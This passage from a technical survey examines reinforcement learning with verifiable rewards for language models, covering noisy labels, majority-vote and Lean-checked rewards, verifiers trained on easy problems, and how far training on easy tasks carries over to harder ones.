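| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

For the Qwen models, using 2,048 problems made little difference at that point. Llama quickly earned full reward on the eight problems but improved much less on new ones, which suggests it was memorizing answers.

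To test wrong labels, the researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own most common mistake. Making up to 30% of the labels wrong did little harm in most settings. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama did clearly worse at 50% and above, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward was almost the same however many labels were wrong, so it was learning the mistakes as easily as the right answers. These results are compatible with the steady losses Zhu and Kang measured, because a model can lose accuracy to wrong labels and still end up better than before training.

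Self-generated rewards were the least reliable of the three. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models trained on mathematics, and a general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding the model's confidence led to collapse in every setting.

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety did not explain Llama's failure. They attribute it instead to less faithful reasoning, meaning that Llama's reasoning less often supported its final answer. According to a language-model judge, many of Llama's correct mathematics answers followed from steps that did not justify them. Rewarding those answers reinforces steps that will not help on other problems. The evidence is less clear outside mathematics. Nearly all models reasoned faithfully on science, and Llama and Qwen were similar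 on graph puzzles, so the researchers had to combine faithfulness with variety to separate the models that learned from those that did not.

An experiment on Llama-3.2-3B gives better support. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. They had first trained some of the copies on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The copy trained on both this text and the reasoning traces did best when reinforcement learning used only eight problems, 70% wrong labels or majority voting. For copies fine-tuned on solutions alone, the additional text did not help with eight problems or majority voting.

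That preparation itself used outside checks, since the researchers kept only traces that ended in a correct answer. Training still needs trusted answers, but at an earlier stage.

### Adding a few outside checks

Checking only the majority answer takes far less work than checking every attempt. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) chose an answer by majority vote among the solver's attempts, then tried to prove it in Lean. If the proof succeeded, attempts with that answer received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0.

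If Lean fails to prove the majority answer, the answer may be wrong, or Lean may just not have found a proof. JURY-RL then compares the remaining answers with each other and favors the more popular ones. Suppose the attempts are 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 7, and Lean cannot prove 6. With the paper's settings, each 5 gets an advantage of about +1.59, each 6 about −0.06, and the others −0.99. This helps if the runner-up is right, but it rewards a wrong answer if the majority was right and Lean couldn't prove it.

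The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | JURY-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL roughly matched training on true answers, even though only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. The errors arose mostly because a model has to translate each problem into Lean first and sometimes mistranslates it. With a language model as the judge, 75.9% of accepted answers were correct.

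JURY-RL's lead over plain voting, 0.9 to 2.8 points, is less certain. In another version, Chen and colleagues rewarded the majority answer even when Lean could not prove it. That version scored 28.26 with the smallest model and 34.16 with the largest, well below plain voting. They attribute the low scores to the reinforcement of false agreement. But rewarding the majority answer whether or not a proof succeeds is the same as plain voting, so the gap of up to 7.3 points must come from differences between training runs or from some unstated detail. That gap is larger than JURY-RL's lead.

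Even a poor check can improve a vote if it does not decide the outcome alone. Gupta and Joshi describe the experiments in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Giving the accepted answers extra weight in the vote beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the verifier rejected made results worse.

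A trainer can also get true labels for some of the problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) first confirmed that wrong majority labels were the main cause of collapse. The labels became less accurate before the solver's performance dropped, and training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong ones.

They then asked which wrong labels are most worth correcting. For each one, they measured the distance between the advantages computed from the majority label and those computed from the true label. If the attempts are 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 7, 2 and 1, and the true answer is 5, the majority label is 6 and the distance is about 4.4. If no attempt matched the true answer, the distance would be about 2.8, because the true label would give every attempt an advantage of zero. Correcting a label is therefore worth more when the solver has already found the right answer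 but a wrong answer won the vote.

Calculating this distance requires the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small networks to estimate the distance from the solver's attempts. The first predicts which majority labels are correct, and the solver trains on those labels unchanged. The second picks the doubtful problems that would be most useful to label, and the system discards the rest. With true labels for 20% of the problems, this method consistently beat majority voting and came much closer to the performance of training with all the labels. In a preliminary test that selected problems by their exact distance, labeling them prevented collapse, while labeling the same number of randomly chosen problems did not.

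## Do verifiers trained on easy problems judge harder ones correctly?

Majority votes and self-judging work best on problems the solver can already nearly solve. For harder problems, developers could train a verifier on easier ones that have reference answers, then use it where no references exist. The method in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), for example, needs reference answers only to label the training solutions, so the trained verifier can judge new solutions without them.

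Checking an answer may be easier than finding one. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number can be impractical, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies the same reasoning to scientific problems, where a solver has to search through many approaches but a verifier examines a single attempt.

Suppose a verifier has learned from the largest-sum task that starting the best sum at zero is a mistake. It might recognize the same mistake in a harder task, such as finding the largest sum of any rectangle in a grid of numbers. But a program for the grid can also fail in new ways, such as by checking only squares, and the easier task contains no examples of that error.

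### Reward models trained on easier competition problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this idea on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with five difficulty levels. They gave the models solutions to the easy problems (levels 1 to 3) but only the questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5). On the easy problems, they trained solvers and process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The reward models learned from labeled examples, not by reinforcement learning.

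A reward model can help choose an answer through weighted voting, in which each solution's vote is weighted by its score. Suppose five solutions give the answers 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. An ordinary vote chooses 6, but 5 wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 0.7.

A 34-billion-parameter solver answered 46.0% of 500 test problems correctly with an ordinary vote among 256 solutions, and 52.5% when a reward model weighted the votes among 1,024 solutions. Sun and colleagues also compared the two methods with equal numbers of solutions. Weighted voting was consistently more accurate, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems.

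They then used a reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter solver with PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training of the solver | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Imitating solutions at all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems, final answers only | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
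| Reinforcement learning on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The 34.0% slightly exceeds the 33.0% of an earlier model that trained with references at every level. But most of the improvement over imitating easy solutions came from easy problems. The percentages imply that the test contained 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. The final method solved 26 more problems than imitation did, and 23 of them were easy. With a different training set, 41 of the 48 additional problems were easy.

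When the researchers used DPO instead of PPO, adding hard questions scored by the reward model also lowered accuracy on hard problems, from 16.0% to 10.7%. The method still used some references for hard problems, because the researchers decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels.

Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit for choosing among programs. They trained a reward model on introductory coding problems, then had it pick one of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter solver. On interview-level problems, 10.7% of the chosen programs passed every test, compared with 3.3% when the solver wrote a single program. On competition problems, the number rose from none to 3 out of 100. As with Weaver, the combination of weak judges, the evidence is therefore better for using such a verifier to choose answers than to train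 a solver.

### From grade-school to competition mathematics

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, tried a larger jump in difficulty by training verifiers only on GSM8K's grade-school problems and testing them on MATH-500. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No", and a solution's score was the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 runs. The usual verifier at the time was a classifier that returned a score without first writing out any reasoning.

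To create examples of this reasoning, the researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro compare solutions with a reference solution and explain any errors. They kept only the explanations that led to the right verdict, then trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to imitate them, again without reinforcement learning.

Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 28% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt and 44.6% when the verifier chose among 32 attempts. The verifier needed about 5 attempts to match the classifier's result with 32.

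A competition solution often contains steps that are no harder than grade-school mathematics, and a verifier can check those steps even if it could not have devised the solution. For example, a solution to a problem about the equation of a line simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, but the constant should be −13. The classifier scored the solution 0.827. The reasoning verifier redid the algebra, found the mistake and scored the solution 0.438.

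The same verifier also improved accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions, but more on high-school questions (from 52.2% to 76.1%) than on college ones (from 47.6% to 56.1%). Zhang and colleagues note that the reasoning verifier's lead over the classifier grew from 0.5 points on elementary mathematics to 3.5 on abstract algebra. However, the abstract algebra test has only 100 questions, so that lead amounts to three or four answers.

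Later benchmarks tested verifiers on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The table gives scores collected in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), with the two easier problem sets first and the two olympiad-level sets last.

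| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, no verifier training | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, no verifier training | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The reward model's training data, PRM800K, consists of solutions to MATH problems, which are easier than the problems in the olympiad sets. The model's score falls by 12 to 18 points between MATH and those sets. *ProcessBench* concludes that existing process reward models struggle to generalize to challenging problems. But GPT-4o, which nobody trained specifically to judge solutions to easy problems, also loses 10 to 12 points, so part of the fall must come from the difficulty of the problems. The reasoning model o1-mini loses much less, which suggests that general reasoning ability matters more than verifier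 training on easier problems.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports a more favorable result. Its 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, trained only on MATH, beat another reward model of the same size on two olympiad sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. This is some evidence of transfer, but the other model was weak. Even its 7-billion-parameter version scored only 22.9 on OlympiadBench and 21.0 on Omni-MATH.

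### Harder problems and stronger solvers

When in use, a verifier trained on easy problems may face harder problems, a better solver than the one that wrote its training solutions, or both. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied these two factors separately and found that they cause different errors.

The study used 15 general-purpose language models as both solvers and verifiers, without training any of them to verify. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each solver attempted every problem 64 times, and a problem counted as hard if the solvers rarely got it right.

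Harder problems mainly increased false negatives, in which a verifier rejects a right answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifiers in this experiment rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the solver's, so they reject a right answer when their own is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false negatives contained such a mistake. The share of wrong answers that verifiers caught did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty.

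Stronger solvers mainly increased false positives. Incorrect solutions from weak solvers often contain visible mistakes, such as contradictions, while those from strong solvers more often miss a case early on but are consistent after that, so they look sound.

The fall in error detection from 68% to 17% that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from this second comparison, in which Qwen2.5-72B checked answers to mathematics problems from a weak solver, Llama-3.1-8B, and a strong one, Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once, so the two solvers faced the same problems. The fall therefore does not show that verifiers trained on easy problems misjudge harder ones, because this verifier had no such training and the problems did not get harder.

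The comparison also does not directly measure what happens during reinforcement learning, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B are separate models, whereas training changes a single solver over time. Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that nobody has measured this shift directly during training. But nearly all the verifiers showed the same overall pattern in all three subject areas, so the result is a reasonable warning. When a verifier rejects only 17% of wrong answers, J cannot exceed 0.17, even if the verifier accepts every right answer.

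A solver's size may matter less than how subtle its mistakes are, since nearly correct programs misled the largest *Aletheia* verifier far more than programs from larger solvers did.

A stronger model is not always a more useful verifier. Zhou and colleagues found that verification accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own solving ability on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones leveled off at about 65%, which corresponds to a J of 0.3 (2 × 0.65 − 1). GPT-4o was little more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for filtering answers from strong solvers.

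### When a higher score is only a shift in the scale

Ordinary tests also accept a larger share of wrong answers from stronger solvers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with a more thorough suite. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

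For verifiers that give scores, the cause can be as simple as using the same threshold for every solver. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500, accepting every answer that scored above a fixed threshold. For 16 of them, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When he instead set the threshold separately for each solver so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce.

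The reward models had given higher scores to everything the larger solver wrote, whether right or wrong. If the score itself is the reward, GRPO cancels a shift that adds 0.2 to every attempt. But if the reward is 1 above a fixed threshold and 0 below it, the same shift can cause many wrong answers to be rewarded. Adjusting the threshold requires some answers by the new solver that are known to be right, and these may be scarce for hard problems.

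Adding judges does not reliably solve the problem. In the same work, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. Taking a majority vote over nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, because the judges shared many mistakes.

### When checking improves the result

A verifier's accuracy does not show how much it helps a particular solver. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measured verifier gain, the improvement from sampling answers until the verifier accepts one:

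verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose the solver is right half the time and the verifier accepts every right answer. If the verifier rejects 68% of wrong answers, then out of every 100 answers it accepts 50 right ones and 16 wrong ones. About 76% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 26 points over the solver alone. If the verifier rejects only 17% of wrong answers, it accepts 41.5 wrong ones per 100, and the gain is less than 5 points.

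Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, again without training them to verify. Checking helped most when the solver and verifier came from different model families, and least when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. One explanation is that recent reasoning models already check their work as they write, so a second check by the same model adds less. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

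Gains also varied by type of task and were largest on mathematical and logical problems. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid row by row, but to check an isolated fact it usually has to know the fact already. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one experiment in which Qwen-2 models were no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at producing them, and another in which models were sometimes better at producing answers than at checking them. The assumption behind easy-to-hard training is therefore more plausible for mathematics and code than for factual recall.

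### Proofs by leading models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on strong models' solutions to hard problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions, most of them proofs, to 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They accepted a step only if it was correct, was properly justified and did not rely on earlier mistakes.

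*Hard2Verify* tested 29 verifiers, including general-purpose models and process reward models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best reward models, scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on the same error-finding task in *Hard2Verify*. Harder problems, better solvers and stricter grading may all have contributed to the drop, so we can't tell how much of it is due to difficulty.

The table shows how five general-purpose models judged individual steps. The acceptance and rejection rates are calculated from the two averages that Pandit and colleagues report for each model.

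| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 0.12 |

GPT-5 did best, with a J of 0.73. The weaker verifiers failed mainly by accepting almost everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single input. The experts rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

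As in the work by Zhou and colleagues, the results depended on the solver. All three leading models caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, more reliably than errors by the other two solvers.

More thinking time improved the verifiers. The F1 score of gpt-oss-120B on individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 at its longest reasoning setting. A majority vote among up to 16 short runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) changes a verifier's internal activations to control how strict it is. This method beat a vote among eight runs by 2.2 points with a seventh of the computation, but the F1 score for Qwen3-8B on *Hard2Verify* in that paper was still only 33.4.

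Pandit and colleagues found that, on nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but it is a weak test. If 60% of a model's steps are right and it accepts all of them, 60% of its verdicts are right. To score higher at judging than at solving, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

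### Adding hard problems to the training data

Measuring how much a verifier loses by training only on easy problems requires training the same model again with hard problems included, which none of these comparisons does. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports such a test, in which verifiers weighted the votes among a solver's answers to geometry problems. The table shows the percentage of hard problems solved.

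| Verifier | Training | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary vote) | None | 42.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | Easy and medium problems | 46.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | None | 47.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | Easy, medium and hard problems | 53.4% |
| 32 billion parameters | Easy, medium and hard problems | 57.6% |

The verifier trained only on easy and medium problems improved on the ordinary vote by 3.3 points, about a third of the 10.5-point gain from the mixed training data. Some of what it learned transferred, but a much larger untrained model did slightly better. The easy-and-medium result comes from one run, while the mixed results average three runs for the smaller verifier and two for the larger one.

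Training only on hard problems worked about as well on hard problems as training on both easy and hard ones, but it made the verifier worse on easier problems. So when references are scarce, it makes sense to put some of the labeling effort into hard problems and keep the easy ones in the training data.

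## Do models trained by reinforcement on easy tasks solve harder ones?

If correct answers are available only for easy tasks, developers can train a solver on those and hope it also improves on harder ones. Verifiers trained on easy tasks generalize only partly to harder ones, and solving a task is usually harder than verifying a solution.

### Early results from fine-tuning

Before reinforcement learning became the usual method, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported that easy data was almost as useful as hard data. They gave language models easy questions with answers, either as examples in the prompt or as data for light fine-tuning, and then tested them on hard questions. The subjects ranged from third-grade science to college physics. Their measure was:

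gap recovered = (score with easy data − score with no data) ÷ (score with hard data − score with no data)

Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions unaided, 58% after seeing easy examples and 60% after seeing hard ones. The easy examples then recover 8 of the 10 points, or 80%. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%, and they suggest that easy examples mainly draw out knowledge the model already has. However, the ratio doesn't measure the size of the gain, since scores of 50%, 50.8% and 51% would also give 80%.

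Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They let models define difficulty instead of people. Using the recorded answers of thousands of language models to six sets of questions, they estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question from this formula:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

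One study sorted each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. On the study's difficulty scale, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The gains from fine-tuning were mostly limited to groups of similar difficulty. They shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than the original.

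The two groups measured difficulty differently, which helps to explain their disagreement. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures often correlated only weakly with what models find hard. On MATH, for example, the number of steps in the solution had a correlation of −0.08 with their difficulty score. A human-chosen "hard" set may therefore contain many questions that models find easy, which would make transfer look better than it is. Some of the weak transfer may also come from a shortage of training data, since a tenth of GSM8K's 1,319 questions is only about 132. Neither group used reinforcement learning.

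### Four ways a task can be harder

Difficulty scores also mix together several kinds of change. The largest-sum task can become harder in at least four ways:

- **Larger instance:** If the solver lists every run of consecutive numbers, a list of 10 numbers has 55 runs and a list of 20 has 210.
- **Longer chain of steps:** The solver has to keep a running total over 200 numbers instead of 20, and each total depends on the one before.
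- **New combination of known skills:** To find the rectangle with the largest sum in a grid, the solver can add up the columns between two rows and then look for the best run among those totals.
- **New method:** A list of a million numbers has about 500 billion runs, so the solver needs a way to find the answer without listing them.

### Larger instances and longer chains

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces 40 generators that write mathematics problems at controlled difficulty levels and compute the answers. One problem is to count the rectangles that can be drawn inside a regular octagon using its sides and diagonals, and a harder version uses a 12-sided polygon. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the two easiest levels.

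The results varied widely by topic. The untrained model solved 30% of one type of logic puzzle, and training raised its score by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points at a harder one. In geometry, the gains were 31 points at the trained levels and 8 points at the harder one. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the score at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%, while the score at level 5 stayed at 3%. Even training on levels 1 to 4 did not raise the level 5 score.

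*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with code. The solver had to write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside a polygon and reports where they are at a given time. The training set contained 6,000 basic tasks of six kinds, such as those with a rotating container or added gravity. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test. The harder evaluation tasks changed settings such as the polygon's number of sides and the speed of the balls.

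In Countdown, a number puzzle, the solver must combine the given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers and tested them on five and six. They treat this as a test of longer chains, because each extra number adds an operation, but the search also grows. Counting duplicates, four numbers allow 7,680 possible expressions and six allow about 31 million.

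The table shows the scores after training. For Countdown, a puzzle counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is right.

| Task and solver | Trained difficulty | One level harder | Harder still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, Qwen3 4B | 70–85% | 50–75% | 15–50% on medium tasks, under 10% on hard ones |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% with three numbers, 94% with four | 68% with five | 41% with six |
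| Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B | 100% with three numbers, 98% with four | 75% with five | 45% with six |

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of longer chains. In its arithmetic word problems, each step uses the result of the one before. After GRPO training on problems with one to five steps, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 16% to 87% on six-step problems, from 5% to 60% on ten-step problems, and from 3% to 27% on problems with 11 to 18 steps. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the longest problems rose from 44% to 87%.

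Training on easy tasks often helps with larger and longer versions of the same task, as it did for Knights and Knaves puzzles with more people than in training. The benefit usually shrinks as tasks become less like those in training, at a rate that depends on the topic and the model.

### New combinations of known skills

*OMEGA* also trained a model on two skills separately and then tested it on problems that need both. Training worked well on most of the separate skills. For example, the score on one type of polygon problem rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But scores on the combined problems rose by only about 6 points in most cases, and some did not rise at all.

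One of the failures combined greatest common divisors with finding the roots of polynomials. In training, the model had separately found the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem was to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so comparing the real roots of the two polynomials would wrongly suggest that they have no common factor. The solver has to realize that polynomials can be factored and compared like whole numbers, and neither set of training problems teaches that.

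Combining separately learned skills worked much better for code. After training on single features of the ball simulation, the solver in *RL Grokking Recipe* passed 60% to 70% of tasks that combined two of them, such as a moving container with gravity. Before training, it had passed almost none.

The researchers attribute the contrast to how skills are combined, which is structural in the simulations and strategic in the mathematics problems. A simulation program can have one function for gravity and another for the moving container, and the solver mostly has to put both into the same loop. In the polynomial problem, the solver has to find a new way to use what it learned.

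This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly, and the experiments differ in other ways. The code solver was a newer model and trained on 6,000 tasks, while the *OMEGA* solver trained on 1,000 problems. Some of the mathematics skills also remained weak. Accuracy on pattern-matching problems rose only from 6% to 22%, and a solver that usually gets one part wrong will usually fail on the combination. For the two combinations with the largest gains, 7.5 and 15 points, replacing either skill with a related one made the gain much smaller.

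Results on Countdown support the structural explanation, because the puzzle's operations also fit together like parts of a program. Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C, and all the four-number puzzles that extend it. The model still learned to solve such puzzles, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, the model could write expressions of this form but almost never used them in the right puzzles.

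Some solution structures were harder than others. Among four-number solutions that end in a division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when each side of the division had two numbers, 77% when the left side had three, as in (A × B − C) ÷ D, and 61% when the right side had three, as in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). The last structure requires the model to write "A ÷" before it has worked out the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model was less affected, scoring 91%, 83% and 80% respectively. Puzzles of the same size can therefore differ a lot in difficulty, so size is only a rough guide to whether training will carry over.

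### Problems that need a new method

Transfer was weakest when the familiar method no longer worked. In one *OMEGA* training problem, the solver counts the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by going through the cases. In the test problem, it must count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases is impractical for a general n, but the solver can subtract the impossible words from the total. Unlimited copies of each letter would give 3ⁿ words, and only the three words that repeat one letter n times are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

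After training, the solver often scored 0% on problems that needed a different approach. The only notable gain, 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. For problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised the score by 56 points on familiar problems but lowered it from 70% to 40% on those that needed a different approach. Rewarding a method that works on easy problems can evidently make the solver less likely to use a better one.

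The ball simulations gave the same result. Some tests used starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly, and the trained solver passed almost none of these tests.

### New ability or greater reliability?

These failures bear on a wider dispute about whether RLVR gives a solver new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers usually test this by giving the solver many attempts at each problem before RLVR. Suppose it succeeds on 1% of attempts at each problem. It then has a 72% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 128 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). If training raises the success rate to 50%, the single-attempt score rises by 49 points, but the solver could already solve most of these problems within 128 attempts.

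Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made this comparison question by question, often with thousands of attempts. In a graph-coloring task, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 12% of single attempts, and the trained model, ProRL, succeeded on 96%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both models solved every question.

Training also made some solutions harder to find. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. All eight trained models in the main comparison lost more questions than they gained, although the losses were small for the larger models. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on worked solutions kept or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning on the same dataset reduced it on four. The training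 method therefore seems to cause at least part of the loss.

*RL Grokking Recipe* provides the best evidence on the other side. The researchers invented a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots, so Qwen3 4B, the model they trained, could not have seen any programs written in it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colors. The model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved all the test puzzles.

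Ordinary GRPO could not start learning because every attempt earned a reward of 0. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which led to a few complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit produced no complete solutions.

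The untrained model failed all 12,800 attempts on the 100 test puzzles. Its average success rate could still be as high as about 0.02%, so training could have only made a very rare success reliable, though an ability that takes thousands of attempts to appear is of little practical use. The result also doesn't show transfer from easy tasks, because the solver trained on the same kind of puzzle it was tested on.

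Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They pre-trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. They then applied GRPO to problems from one of four ranges, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

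On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the score with one attempt but never the score with 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised the 128-attempt score on longer problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations, which the training had not covered. The gain was as much as 42% when the researchers chose the difficulty well, but it disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or too hard.

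Both sides may therefore be right about their own experiments. Common mathematics and coding benchmarks resemble material that models have already seen, so reinforcement mostly makes the models more reliable. Models had more to learn from Manufactoria and the longer word problems. The models in this experiment had only 100 million parameters, so the exact boundaries will not apply to larger ones, but the pattern fits the results from *OMEGA*, where level 5 was too far from anything the solver could do.

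Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in zoos to teachers in schools, while keeping the underlying arithmetic the same. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to the new setting if simple examples of it had made up at least 1% of the pre-training data, but not if there had been almost none. A solver seems to need some initial ability at a new kind of task before rewards can help.

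### Why long problems are so much harder

Greater reliability on short tasks can still greatly improve success on long ones. Suppose a problem consists of ten blocks, a mistake in any block ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A solver that gets each block right 50% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. At 90% per block, the probability rises to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

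Raising the solver's success rate per block from 50% to 90% makes it about 350 times as likely to finish a ten-block problem, because the per-block rates multiply. In a test with few attempts, this would look like a new ability. The same multiplication explains why accuracy falls so quickly on longer problems. To solve 90% of ten-block problems, the solver would have to get about 99% of blocks right.

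Real solvers do not always have a constant success rate per block. *OMEGA* examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix problems and found that calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning on the easiest level but below 40% on a much harder one, where guesses made up a larger share. The calculations the model did carry out were more accurate on the harder problems, so some of the fall in accuracy came from skipping work, which the simple formula leaves out.

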